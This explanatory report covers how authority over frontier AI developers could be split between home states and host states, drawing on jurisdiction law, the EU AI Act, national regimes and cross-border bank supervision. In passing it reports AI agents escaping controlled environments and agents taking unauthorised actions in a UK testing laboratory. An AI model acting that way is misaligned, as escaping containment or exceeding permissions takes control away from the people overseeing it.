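# Home-State Oversight and Host-State Emergency Powers over Frontier AI Developers

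## What are the home and host states of an AI developer?

Under home-state oversight, the country where a company is based takes primary responsibility for supervising it, including its activities abroad. Under host-state emergency powers, other countries where the company sells its products, or where those products do damage, may intervene when they cannot wait for the home authorities. Bank supervisors have long divided their work in roughly this way. The question of how to divide oversight now arises for artificial intelligence because a few companies in a few countries build the most capable models, and people everywhere use them or are affected by them.

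A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its home state is the one that other states treat as its base, and whose authorities would be primarily responsible for overseeing it. A host state is any other state where people can buy or use the developer's models, where the models run, or where they have effects. A frontier developer's home state is harder to identify than a steelworks's, because the developer can register in one country, write its software in another and serve its customers from a third.

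### How a model crosses borders

A developer makes a model by running a very large computation over text and other data on thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file of numbers called the model's weights. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counts only five to ten American firms at that level.

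Once the weights exist, the developer can copy them to any data centre with suitable chips. Each copy answers users' requests, which is called inference. A firm other than the developer can run the inference, so *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats the developer, the deployer who serves the model and the end user as separate roles.

Customers often don't know where inference happens. According to *Data residency*, Anthropic's guide for business customers, a request may by default run in any available geography, and a customer who wants it to stay in the United States pays 10% more on recent models. A separate setting controls where the data is stored afterwards, and the United States is currently the only choice. Microsoft's *Deployment types* describes much the same default for the models on its cloud, with American, European and single-region options. Microsoft's European zone includes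 Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, so even choosing "Europe" does not limit a request to a single legal territory. OpenAI's *Data residency for ChatGPT* likewise distinguishes where content is stored from where the model runs.

Developers are concentrated in far fewer places than their servers, so most governments will only ever be host states. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, as The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, and California alone drew more than three quarters of American private investment in AI. The best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which passed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding,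 according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The test was narrow, but it shows that a government worried about frontier models has to consider Beijing as well as Washington.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers use the word "jurisdiction" for several powers that people often confuse. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) distinguishes the authority to make rules, to decide disputes and to enforce compliance. A state has considerable freedom to make rules about conduct abroad but almost no authority to enforce them there.

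The distinction goes back to the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. A French and a Turkish ship had collided on the high seas, Turkish nationals had died, and a Turkish court put a French national on trial. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless customary law or a treaty permits it. The court gave states far more freedom to make rules, and its wording suggested that they may make any rule that international law does not forbid. Kamminga thinks this is more permissive than state practice, which requires a sufficient connection between the state and the conduct.

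Three kinds of connection matter most for AI companies:

- **Territory.** A state may regulate what happens on its soil, including an act that begins there and ends elsewhere, or the reverse. A server in the country or a sale to a resident will usually do.
- **Nationality.** A state's law can follow its own companies abroad. The United States stretches this to the foreign subsidiaries of American parents in its sanctions rules, over the protests of other governments.
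- **Effects.** A state may regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. American courts developed this ground in competition law and the EU has used it against American technology firms, though states still disagree about its exact limits.

Another ground for jurisdiction, the protective principle, covers acts abroad that threaten a state's security or the working of its government. It might apply to an AI-assisted attack on a ministry, but the conditions for using it are vague.

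Ryngaert cautions in *International jurisdiction law* that a state's criminal jurisdiction over internet content is doubtful when users there can merely reach the content and nobody aimed it at them, because the uploader cannot know every criminal law in the world. By analogy, a developer that advertises in Brazil and bills Brazilian customers has little reason to object if Brazil regulates it, while a developer whose service a few Brazilians reach by disguising their location has a stronger objection. Ryngaert also points out that none of these grounds for jurisdiction formally outranks the others, so several states can lawfully make rules for the same model at the same time.

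A host state has trouble enforcing its rules because its officials cannot inspect an office, seize a server or arrest an executive in another country without that country's consent. A growing number of Western states order companies under their jurisdiction to hand over data from servers abroad, but whether this is lawful remains unsettled. A host state can also make access to its customers conditional on compliance, as the EU did with data protection, and a company that wants those customers will change its conduct elsewhere too. This works well for the EU but much less well for a country whose customers the company could do without.

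### Five ways to find a home

A company usually has the nationality of the state under whose law it is incorporated. The International Court of Justice gave the most weight to place of incorporation in the *Barcelona Traction* case between Belgium and Spain. Regulators there can bind the company wherever it acts and place duties on its directors. But incorporation is a matter of paperwork, and each company in a corporate group has its own place of incorporation.

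Headquarters gives a regulator a more physical basis for oversight, because inspectors can enter the building, take records and question the people who work there. But headquarters and the training site can be in different countries, and proposals do not always choose between them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) asks how a government can make safe the systems trained on its territory "or by companies headquartered in its territory". Two governments could claim the same model under that wording. Even the headquarters test can be ambiguous. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which lists models by their developer's country, places Google DeepMind under both the United Kingdom and the United States.

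A narrower test is where people make the safety decisions: what to test, whether to release, and when to withdraw. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the best reason for it, although they wrote about American law and not about dividing authority between countries. They want regulators to look at a developer's procedures and activities as a whole, such as how it guards its technical secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders, because the measurable properties of any one model go out of date so fast. A regulator that works this way must be able to reach the people in charge. (EU data-protection law has a related idea in its "main establishment" test.) But it is hard to prove where a decision was made, because outsiders seldom see the process and a board can meet anywhere.

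The location of a model's weights matters for security because a state with a copy on its soil can seize it or order the company to guard it. But location may not identify a single state. A developer may keep copies in several countries, and once it publishes the weights, anyone in any country can download them.

The location of the computing also matters, because the state where the chips are located can send inspectors or cut the power. But it has to be clear which computing counts. Ansari observes that existing thresholds, including the one in the EU AI Act, are based on the computation used in training, while developers now get an increasing share of a model's ability from inference, the computation it does when it answers. Training and inference may happen in different countries, and the inference site can change from one request to the next.

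The United States also has a nationality claim over data centres abroad that American companies operate. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. These figures are rough because they rest on public reports up to the third quarter of 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. They also warn that a legal claim does not by itself give a state control, which depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

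### One company, four states

Larkfield, a hypothetical AI developer, is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters and safety team in San Francisco. It trains its models in Texas. An Irish subsidiary signs the contracts with customers outside the United States. A data centre in a Gulf state, run by an American cloud operator, stores a copy of the model weights and serves several million users in Brazil, where Larkfield has no office.

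| Test | State it points to | What that state can do on its own | How Larkfield could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | United States for the parent, Ireland for the subsidiary | Bind that company by its own law | Re-register, or sign contracts through another subsidiary |
| Headquarters | United States | Inspect offices, take records, question staff | Move its senior people, slowly and at great cost |
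| Safety decisions | United States | Order changes to testing and release | Give a board in Dublin the formal last word |
| Weights | United States and the Gulf state | Secure or seize the copy on its soil | Copy the file elsewhere and delete the old one |
| Computing | United States for training, the Gulf state for Brazilian requests | Stop the machines | Send the requests to another data centre |

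Brazil is not in the table. Suppose Larkfield's newest model helps criminals break into Brazilian payment systems. Brazil has a sound claim to make rules because the model is sold there and has effects there. It can tell Brazilian network operators to block the service and Brazilian firms to stop using it. It can also fine the Irish subsidiary, but if the subsidiary has no assets in Brazil, Brazil would need Irish help to collect.

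The Gulf state could shut down the servers at once, but Larkfield might reroute Brazilian traffic through another region the same day. Ireland could forbid the subsidiary from signing new contracts, but nobody in the Dublin office knows how to repair the model. Only the United States can compel the people who could retrain it or withdraw it everywhere. It could probably also reach the Gulf servers through their American operator.

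The last column shows how Larkfield might choose its regulator. If the law defines home by incorporation, the company can change its home by reincorporating, which takes lawyers and a filing fee. If home is where safety decisions are made, but the company's organisation chart counts as evidence, placing three directors in Dublin may be enough. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage, and researchers publishing with LawAI, an institute for law and AI, list it among four reasons for states to coordinate their rules. International law offers a partial remedy. Ryngaert describes an anti-evasion ground on which states, mostly in financial law, disregard arrangements that have no business purpose except to escape a rule. This would probably cover the three directors but not a company that really moved its safety staff to Ireland. Perhaps it should not cover that company, since Irish inspectors could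 then question the staff.

The best candidate for an AI developer's home state is the state where the people who decide on training and release do their work. This will normally be the state of the headquarters, and the parent company's place of incorporation can settle doubtful cases. Weights and computing are poor tests of home because they move too easily, though they give the states that have them real power.

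### Hosts with and without a lever

Host states' powers over a developer differ greatly. A state with a market, such as Brazil, can deny the developer access to customers there, while one with data centres can shut down the machines even if hardly anyone there uses the model. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) takes up a division of the world drawn from a census of public cloud hardware: a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Hosting a data centre may still give a state less power than it seems, since domestic operators accounted for only 11% of investment value in Richardson and colleagues' data.

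Some states have none of a developer's customers or machines but are still exposed to harm from its models. Even if Larkfield refused to serve a small country, a user elsewhere could turn the model against that country's hospitals. Axios reported that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in April 2026 that frontier AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. An exposed state has a legal claim based on the effects but nothing within its borders to switch off, so a power to act only there helps it little unless a better-placed state acts on its behalf.

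A state can be both a home state and a host state, for different developers. The United States is the home state of OpenAI, and it is a host state of Moonshot AI when Americans use that company's Kimi models.

### Who decides?

Under customary law alone, the United States, Ireland, the Gulf state and Brazil each write their own rules for Larkfield and enforce them where they can. They do not need to agree on which state is Larkfield's home. The company may face conflicting orders, and it may ignore a government whose market it does not need.

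Suppose instead that the home state alone decides. The other three states then accept American supervision in place of their own, which is called mutual recognition, and in a crisis Brazil can only ask Washington to act. International law does not require Brazil to accept this, because its authority over its own territory does not depend on American consent. Brazil would have to give up its power to act, by treaty or statute.

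In the remaining arrangement, the home state leads while host states keep emergency powers. An American authority would be the lead regulator, meaning the one the others accept as primarily responsible for Larkfield, and would handle testing and routine supervision. Brazil could still issue an emergency measure, which is a temporary order made before the lead regulator has decided or the ordinary procedure has finished. For example, it could suspend the model in Brazil while the Americans investigated. Because what happened next would depend on a decision from Washington, the two governments would have to agree beforehand that Larkfield's home is the United States and not Ireland.

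## Who has authority over frontier developers now?

Governments have made no such agreement about AI developers. Each applies its own law to the companies it can reach, and their powers range from demanding a model's weights to requesting a voluntary test. The EU has the most detailed powers over models, although it is mainly a host jurisdiction.

### The EU's powers over models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Even a free release counts if it is part of a commercial activity, according to the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Larkfield would therefore come under the Act even if it closed its Irish subsidiary and sold to Germans directly from San Francisco.

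The Act has separate rules for models and for systems. A system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, police most systems. Article 88 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive jurisdiction over the rules for models, which it exercises through its AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. A French regulator concerned about Larkfield's model therefore cannot open its own case under the model rules.

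Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. Developers of the most capable models, classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

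The Commission can start by demanding documents and information under *Article 91* of the amended Act. If these leave doubts about compliance, it can test the model under *Article 92* after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate a danger to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the testers can have. They may ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers were doing.

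Under *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, or withholds information or access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101*. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

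These steps could take months, so the July regulation also provides for emergency measures. The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. An order requires both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie infringement, meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. If Larkfield had followed every rule, the danger alone would not justify an order, even if its model helped criminals break into payment systems. The article that creates the power sets no expiry date for an order.

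A developer might also challenge the power to ban sales, arguing that it falls outside the two provisions of the Act under which the Commission adopted the regulation. Those provisions concern how the Commission runs evaluations and fining proceedings. The Commission would presumably reply that Article 93 already lets it seek a model's withdrawal.

For now, the Commission's first choice is to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and use its formal powers if those fail, according to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its own account of the change in August. It may not have the staff to do much else. Christoph says the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small and outside evaluators are even scarcer, and he cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The rules on independence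 could make evaluators harder to find, because the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, and many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

An American or British test report could be useful evidence for the Commission, but it cannot replace the Commission's own evaluation. Under Article 93, measures against systemic risk depend on an evaluation under Article 92, and neither article requires the Commission to wait for a developer's home authority or accept its findings. Christoph points to an international network that is developing shared evaluation methods and includes the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Shared methods would make it easier for governments to use each other's results but would not oblige them to do so.

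### What national authorities can still do

Member states have a separate procedure for AI systems that is closer to a host-state emergency power. Suppose a firm in Madrid uses Larkfield's model to build a tool that reads employees' emotions from their faces, which the Act generally prohibits at work. Under *Article 79*, the Spanish authority evaluates the tool and, if it finds a breach, orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it. The firm has at most 15 working days to comply, and the authority can set a shorter deadline.

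If the firm does not comply, Spain must provisionally restrict or ban the tool on its own market and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects in time, the law treats the measure as justified. If one does, the Commission decides under Article 81, and the measure apparently stays in force until then. If the Commission sides with Spain, every member state must restrict the tool; otherwise Spain must lift the measure.

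| Stage | Most breaches | Prohibited practices |
|---|---|---|
| The firm corrects the system | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Other authorities object, counted from Spain's notification | 3 months | 30 days |
| The Commission decides a dispute, counted from the same notification | 6 months | 60 days |

The table leaves out the first evaluation, for which Article 79 sets no deadline. An authority could spend months on it and must finish it before giving any orders.

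Two further articles cover high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment and border control. Article 80 deals with systems that their providers have wrongly classed as not high-risk. Article 82 allows a national authority to act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The Commission's interim power over models does not cover models that comply but are dangerous.

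These procedures are of little use against frontier developers at present because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules. They will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 79 to 82. When a national authority notifies a ban, it must indicate whether the cause is a prohibited practice, a high-risk system's failure to meet its requirements, a flaw in a technical standard, or a breach of the transparency rules. Until the high-risk rules apply, it can rely on little besides the prohibitions and the transparency rules.

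The Omnibus also amended Article 75 so that the AI Office, not national authorities, supervises a system if the same company or corporate group makes both the system and its underlying model. Spain can still act against the Madrid firm's tool, but only the AI Office can act against Larkfield's own chatbot under the AI Act. There are exceptions for critical infrastructure, the courts, regulated products, and some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

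If Spain suspects that Larkfield's chatbot breaks the Act, it must send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must say whether it will use its powers without undue delay, and within four months at most. It must notify the Spanish authority before it restricts a system on the Spanish market, but the authority cannot veto the restriction.

Spain keeps some powers outside this arrangement. The Act does not affect member states' authority over national security, so a Spanish ministry facing an AI-assisted attack could rely on Spanish security law. EU data-protection law also still applies, with its own regulators and urgent procedure.

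### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. The AI Act largely does not cover this internal use, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. After AI agents had escaped from controlled environments, Stijn Huijts of the law firm Geradin Partners argued that internal research models generally fall outside the Act, so an incident in a developer's own test environment may not be covered either.

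The exclusion has some limits. A company that puts an AI system into service in the EU for its own use can come under the rules for AI systems, so an internal assistant at Larkfield's Dublin office might be covered. The Commission also expects developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it may know that a model exists well before it has any power to test it.

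### The United States

In the United States, no federal statute gives an agency a general power to test frontier models or order their withdrawal. A June 2026 executive order provides for federal testing, but developers' participation is voluntary. In September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

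Bills pending in Congress would allow the government to suspend a model. For now, Washington has to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. It can restrict exports, as it did with an order in June 2026. As a host, it can ban technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary, as the Commerce Department did with the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024. It could presumably do the same to Moonshot AI's paid service, though a ban would not delete the copies of Kimi that Americans had already downloaded.

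States require developers to disclose more than Congress does. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which gives California some information about models that the EU's rules mostly miss. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not empower officials to test a model or take it off the market.

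New York's *RAISE Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois also has its own frontier AI law. If Brazil needed to call an American authority about Larkfield in a crisis, that authority might be an office in Sacramento that is entitled to receive reports but has no power to stop anything.

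### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

The UK's AI Security Institute is a well-known testing body, but no statute obliges developers to use it. The institute is part of a government department and tests models by agreement with the companies. Anthropic reportedly decided not to submit its model Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release. If so, the institute could not have compelled the company to submit it.

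British regulators have compulsory powers over some uses of AI. Under the *Online Safety Act* (2023), the communications regulator Ofcom can fine services within the law's scope and ask a court to order internet providers to block access to them. The law covers a chatbot only if it has certain features, such as searching the web or letting users share content. Because the law addresses harmful content, it would be poorly suited to regulating a model that was good at hacking into banks.

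China has stronger powers over services offered to its public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion. Officials can inspect a provider, make it explain its training data and algorithms, and, in serious cases, suspend its service. The internet regulator can have a service from abroad blocked if it breaks the rules. The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they leave much the same gap as the EU's Act.

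South Korea's *AI Basic Act*, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company above certain levels of revenue or use must appoint a domestic representative, who deals with the science ministry on matters such as safety reports. The company is responsible if the representative breaks the law in that role. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them.

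The representative gives the ministry someone in Seoul to call and send orders to, but that person could probably do no more about a dangerous model than Larkfield's Dublin office could. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

### Overlap without a lead

| Jurisdiction | Who can demand information | Who can test without consent | Who can order a restriction |
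|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models | Commission | Commission | Commission |
| EU, systems built by other firms | National authorities | National authorities | National authorities, subject to review by the Commission |
| US federal government | No general power over frontier models | Nobody, under the June order | Only under laws made for other purposes, such as export controls |
| California | Emergency office, through required reports | Nobody, under its frontier law | Nobody, under its frontier law |
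| UK | Sector regulators, within their fields | Not the AI Security Institute | Sector regulators or courts, within their fields |
| China | Internet regulator and other ministries | Officials, through assessments and inspections of public services | The same authorities |
| South Korea | Science ministry | Science ministry can investigate suspected violations | Science ministry, for violations |

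Most of these rows could apply to the same Larkfield model at once. The Commission could be examining its weights while California waited for an incident report and the Korean ministry wrote to the representative in Seoul. These laws do not create a shared file or set the order in which the authorities should act.

California and the EU have arrangements that resemble exceptions. California's emergency office can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, but this provision does not extend to foreign governments. The EU is a more serious exception, because the Commission acts as a lead regulator across 27 countries. Member states have given it most of their AI Act powers over frontier developers, but they keep provisional powers over systems that other firms build.

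But EU law puts the Commission in charge whether or not the developer is based in Europe, so for an American company it is still a host authority. If the Commission withdrew Larkfield's model from the European market while officials in Washington considered it safe, Larkfield would have to stop selling the model in Europe but could keep selling it elsewhere. Neither the Commission nor Washington would have to explain its decision to the other.

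## Why should the home state lead, and why might it fail?

If governments wanted a single authority to lead oversight of Larkfield, an American one would be the natural choice. It could reach the people who run the company and the machines that train its models, and it could build a specialist staff that few other governments could afford. The company would no longer have to satisfy half a dozen regulators with different demands. These are good reasons, but they assume that the American authority would act even when most of the people in danger were Brazilian.

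### Reach and willingness

With a suitable statute, only the United States could compel the people who can repair or withdraw Larkfield's model. Governments' access to real models follows a similar pattern. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations and developers had supplied versions with weaker safeguards. Testers need such versions to find out what a model could do for a criminal who bypassed its refusals.

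Foreign testers have less secure access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute did not have Mythos 5.1, and it wrote in a September letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States did. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the letter and a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Washington changed its position in October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that the British AI minister still conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

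The dispute is good evidence that the home government has the most power over developers, since it could apparently decide whether anyone else saw the models. But it also shows that a home government can use that power for its own purposes. Even if CAISI established that Larkfield's model helps criminals break into payment systems, officials in Washington might decide that losses in Brazil did not justify holding back an American product.

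### Continuous supervision and scarce expertise

An audit gives a regulator information about a company on one date. A model can become more dangerous between audits if its developer trains it further, gives it new tools or uses it to help build the next model.

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, therefore proposes supervision, an approach that grew out of banking. Supervisors can gather private information by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees at every level. They also have discretion over how to use it, from giving informal advice to delaying a launch or, in extreme cases, revoking a licence. The legislature would give them this leverage by barring companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless they submitted to supervision.

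Wills thinks supervision suits frontier AI because fixed rules go out of date quickly and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Supervisors can watch for a danger without imposing a rule against it, and act once they have evidence. They could also learn about models that a company uses internally, which the EU's AI Act mostly does not regulate.

But supervision takes a lot of people. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest American bank groups. If twenty governments each tried to build such a team for Larkfield, they would compete with one another, and with companies that pay much more, for the few people who could do the work. Each team would also be another target for spies, since it would hold some of the company's secrets. One team close to the headquarters would be cheaper and safer. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of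 Frontier AI Developers*, adds that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can work, because it gives officials so much discretion.

The home state may not have the best experts, though. NDTV Profit calls the British institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said the institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. That is one expert's opinion, but the institute's results support it. In April it found that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August it caught OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory.

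CEPA, an American think tank, says the institute recruited leading staff from Google DeepMind and other laboratories. Yet *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, describes Britain as home to no major AI developer, which is true only if Google DeepMind counts as American. If the home state must always lead, stronger testers elsewhere could have to wait for permission from weaker ones.

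The lead regulator could avoid this by using other countries' testers. The British government has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, wants the testers to stay out of regulation because they would lose their standing as independent experts if they enforced rules. The scarcity of experts is a reason to share them, but it does not determine which government should make the decisions.

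### One authority or several

Suppose the model is helping criminals in Brazil and Larkfield has written a repair. Brazil orders Larkfield to install it at once, while South Korea forbids any change until its investigators have examined the faulty version. If the same copy of the model serves both countries, Larkfield cannot obey both orders. A lead regulator could tell Larkfield to preserve a copy for the Korean investigators and then repair the one in use. When several authorities share a task, each may also assume that another is doing it. With one regulator in the lead, legislators and victims would know whom to blame if the repair came too late.

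But if only one authority checks a model, its mistake affects every country. If two competent regulators each miss one dangerous model in five, and they check independently, both will miss only one in 25. The improvement is smaller in practice, because they are likely to use similar tests and the same documents from the developer.

Adding regulators also adds false alarms. If five authorities each independently reject one safe model in ten by mistake, and any of them can stop a release everywhere, they will block about 41% of safe models. It therefore makes sense to let several authorities examine a model without giving each a worldwide veto.

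The second opinion is more useful while the tests are unreliable, because a home regulator that used the best available methods could still be wrong. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the British institute told the prime minister in November that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

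### Who pays for a pause?

A well-informed home authority may also make the wrong decision because it counts only what happens at home. Suppose, using invented figures, that Larkfield could pause its newest model everywhere for three months at a cost of $60 billion. The home state would bear $50 billion of this, because the company, most of its shareholders and many of its customers are there, and the host states would bear $10 billion. If the danger is serious, the pause would avoid $100 billion of harm, $30 billion of it in the home state and $70 billion in the host states. If the danger is minor, the pause would avoid only $40 billion of harm, split in the same proportions.

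| | World | Home state | Host states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the pause | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Serious danger: harm avoided | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Serious danger: net gain from pausing | +40 | −20 | +60 |
| Minor danger: harm avoided | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Minor danger: net gain from pausing | −20 | −38 | +18 |

The home state refuses a pause when the danger is serious enough to justify one for the world as a whole, and host states demand a pause when the danger is too minor to justify one. This can happen even if everyone involved is honest and well informed.

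A pause benefits the world if it prevents more than 60 in harm. The home state bears 30% of the harm, so it benefits only if the total exceeds about 167. The hosts bear the other 70% and benefit if the total exceeds about 14. Between 14 and 60, the hosts are too strict, and between 60 and 167, the home state is too lenient. Above 167, they all want a pause. The home state's bias is therefore most dangerous when the harm is serious abroad but tolerable at home, such as a wave of fraud against Brazilian banks.

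The bias disappears if the home state's share of the cost equals its share of the harm. A state with half of Larkfield's revenue and half of the victims would make the right decision out of self-interest. The hosts could also pay for the pause. When the danger is serious, they gain 60 from it, so they could give the home state 30 and leave everyone better off. But they would have to agree on the payment while the attacks were under way, and each host would prefer the others to pay.

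### Evidence from banks

Economists have studied the same problem in banking, where a supervisor must decide whether to intervene in a weak bank or let it keep operating. *Supervising Cross-Border Banks* (Beck, Todorov and Wagner, 2014) models a bank that has invested 1. With probability λ, the investment pays R, which is more than 1. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the bank's failure costs the wider economy c. Closing the bank early recovers the original 1.

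Keeping the bank open is worth λR − (1 − λ)c, so a supervisor that weighed everyone's interests would close it whenever this was less than 1, which happens when λ is below (1 + c)/(R + c). A national supervisor makes the same comparison but weighs only the interests of depositors, shareholders and borrowers in its own country.

How strict a national supervisor is depends on which of the bank's shareholders, depositors and borrowers are abroad. When the bank takes a risk, its shareholders receive the gain if it succeeds, but depositors and borrowers share the loss if it fails. Foreign depositors or borrowers therefore make the supervisor more lenient, because other countries bear more of the loss, while foreign shareholders make it stricter, because other countries receive more of the gain. If the same proportion of each group is foreign, these effects cancel out and the supervisor makes the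 right decision, however large that proportion is.

Beck and colleagues illustrate this with R at 1.085, c at 0.5 and deposits that fund 90% of the bank:

| Bank | Supervisor closes it if its chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| Entirely domestic | 94.6% |
| Half the deposits are foreign | 92.5% |
| Half the assets, such as loans, are foreign | 93.6% |
| Half the shares are foreign-owned | 97.2% |

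They looked at 55 banks in 15 countries where governments intervened between 2007 and 2009. They gauged how long each supervisor had waited by how much insurance against the bank's default cost three days before the intervention. A high price meant the bank was already in a bad state.

The results matched the model. Each additional percentage point of foreign ownership was associated with an insurance price 0.84% to 0.98% lower, which means supervisors had stepped in earlier. Each additional point of foreign deposits or assets was associated with a price 0.78% to 1.3% higher. The three large Icelandic banks, which had many foreign depositors and almost entirely domestic owners, were among those with the highest prices.

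The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The simple correlations were not statistically significant, and the pattern appeared only after the researchers controlled for other differences, such as the bank's size and whether the state owned part of it. The pattern held when they added 40 banks in which governments had not intervened. They found no consistent difference between countries with one supervisory agency and countries with several, which slightly weakens the case for a single authority, although each country's agencies all belonged to the same state.

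The model also predicts that a host supervisor tends to be too strict with a subsidiary, a separate local company whose profits go to owners abroad. When a bank has a large foreign business, its home supervisor tends to be too lenient about its foreign branches, which are part of the parent bank. Both errors occur in the Larkfield example.

### The financial trilemma

On the related question of who pays to rescue a bank, Schoenmaker (2011) argues in *The Financial Trilemma* that countries can have any two of stable finance, integrated banking and national control of financial policy, but not all three.

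In Schoenmaker's model, rescuing a failing bank costs C and brings total benefits of B, and the home country receives a share h of the benefits. The rescue is worthwhile for the world if B is greater than C, but the home country will pay for it alone only if its own benefits, h × B, cover the cost. So h must be at least C/B. If a rescue costs 60 and brings benefits of 100, the home country must receive at least 60% of them. If its share is smaller, the governments have to improvise a deal, each holds back, and the bank closes even though saving it was worthwhile.

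By this measure Europe had the greatest difficulty. Among the 60 largest banks in 2005, American banks had on average 78% of their activity at home, Asian-Pacific banks 86% and European banks only 53%. Schoenmaker says countries can either reverse some of the integration by making foreign banks set up local subsidiaries with their own capital, or move supervision and rescues to the European level.

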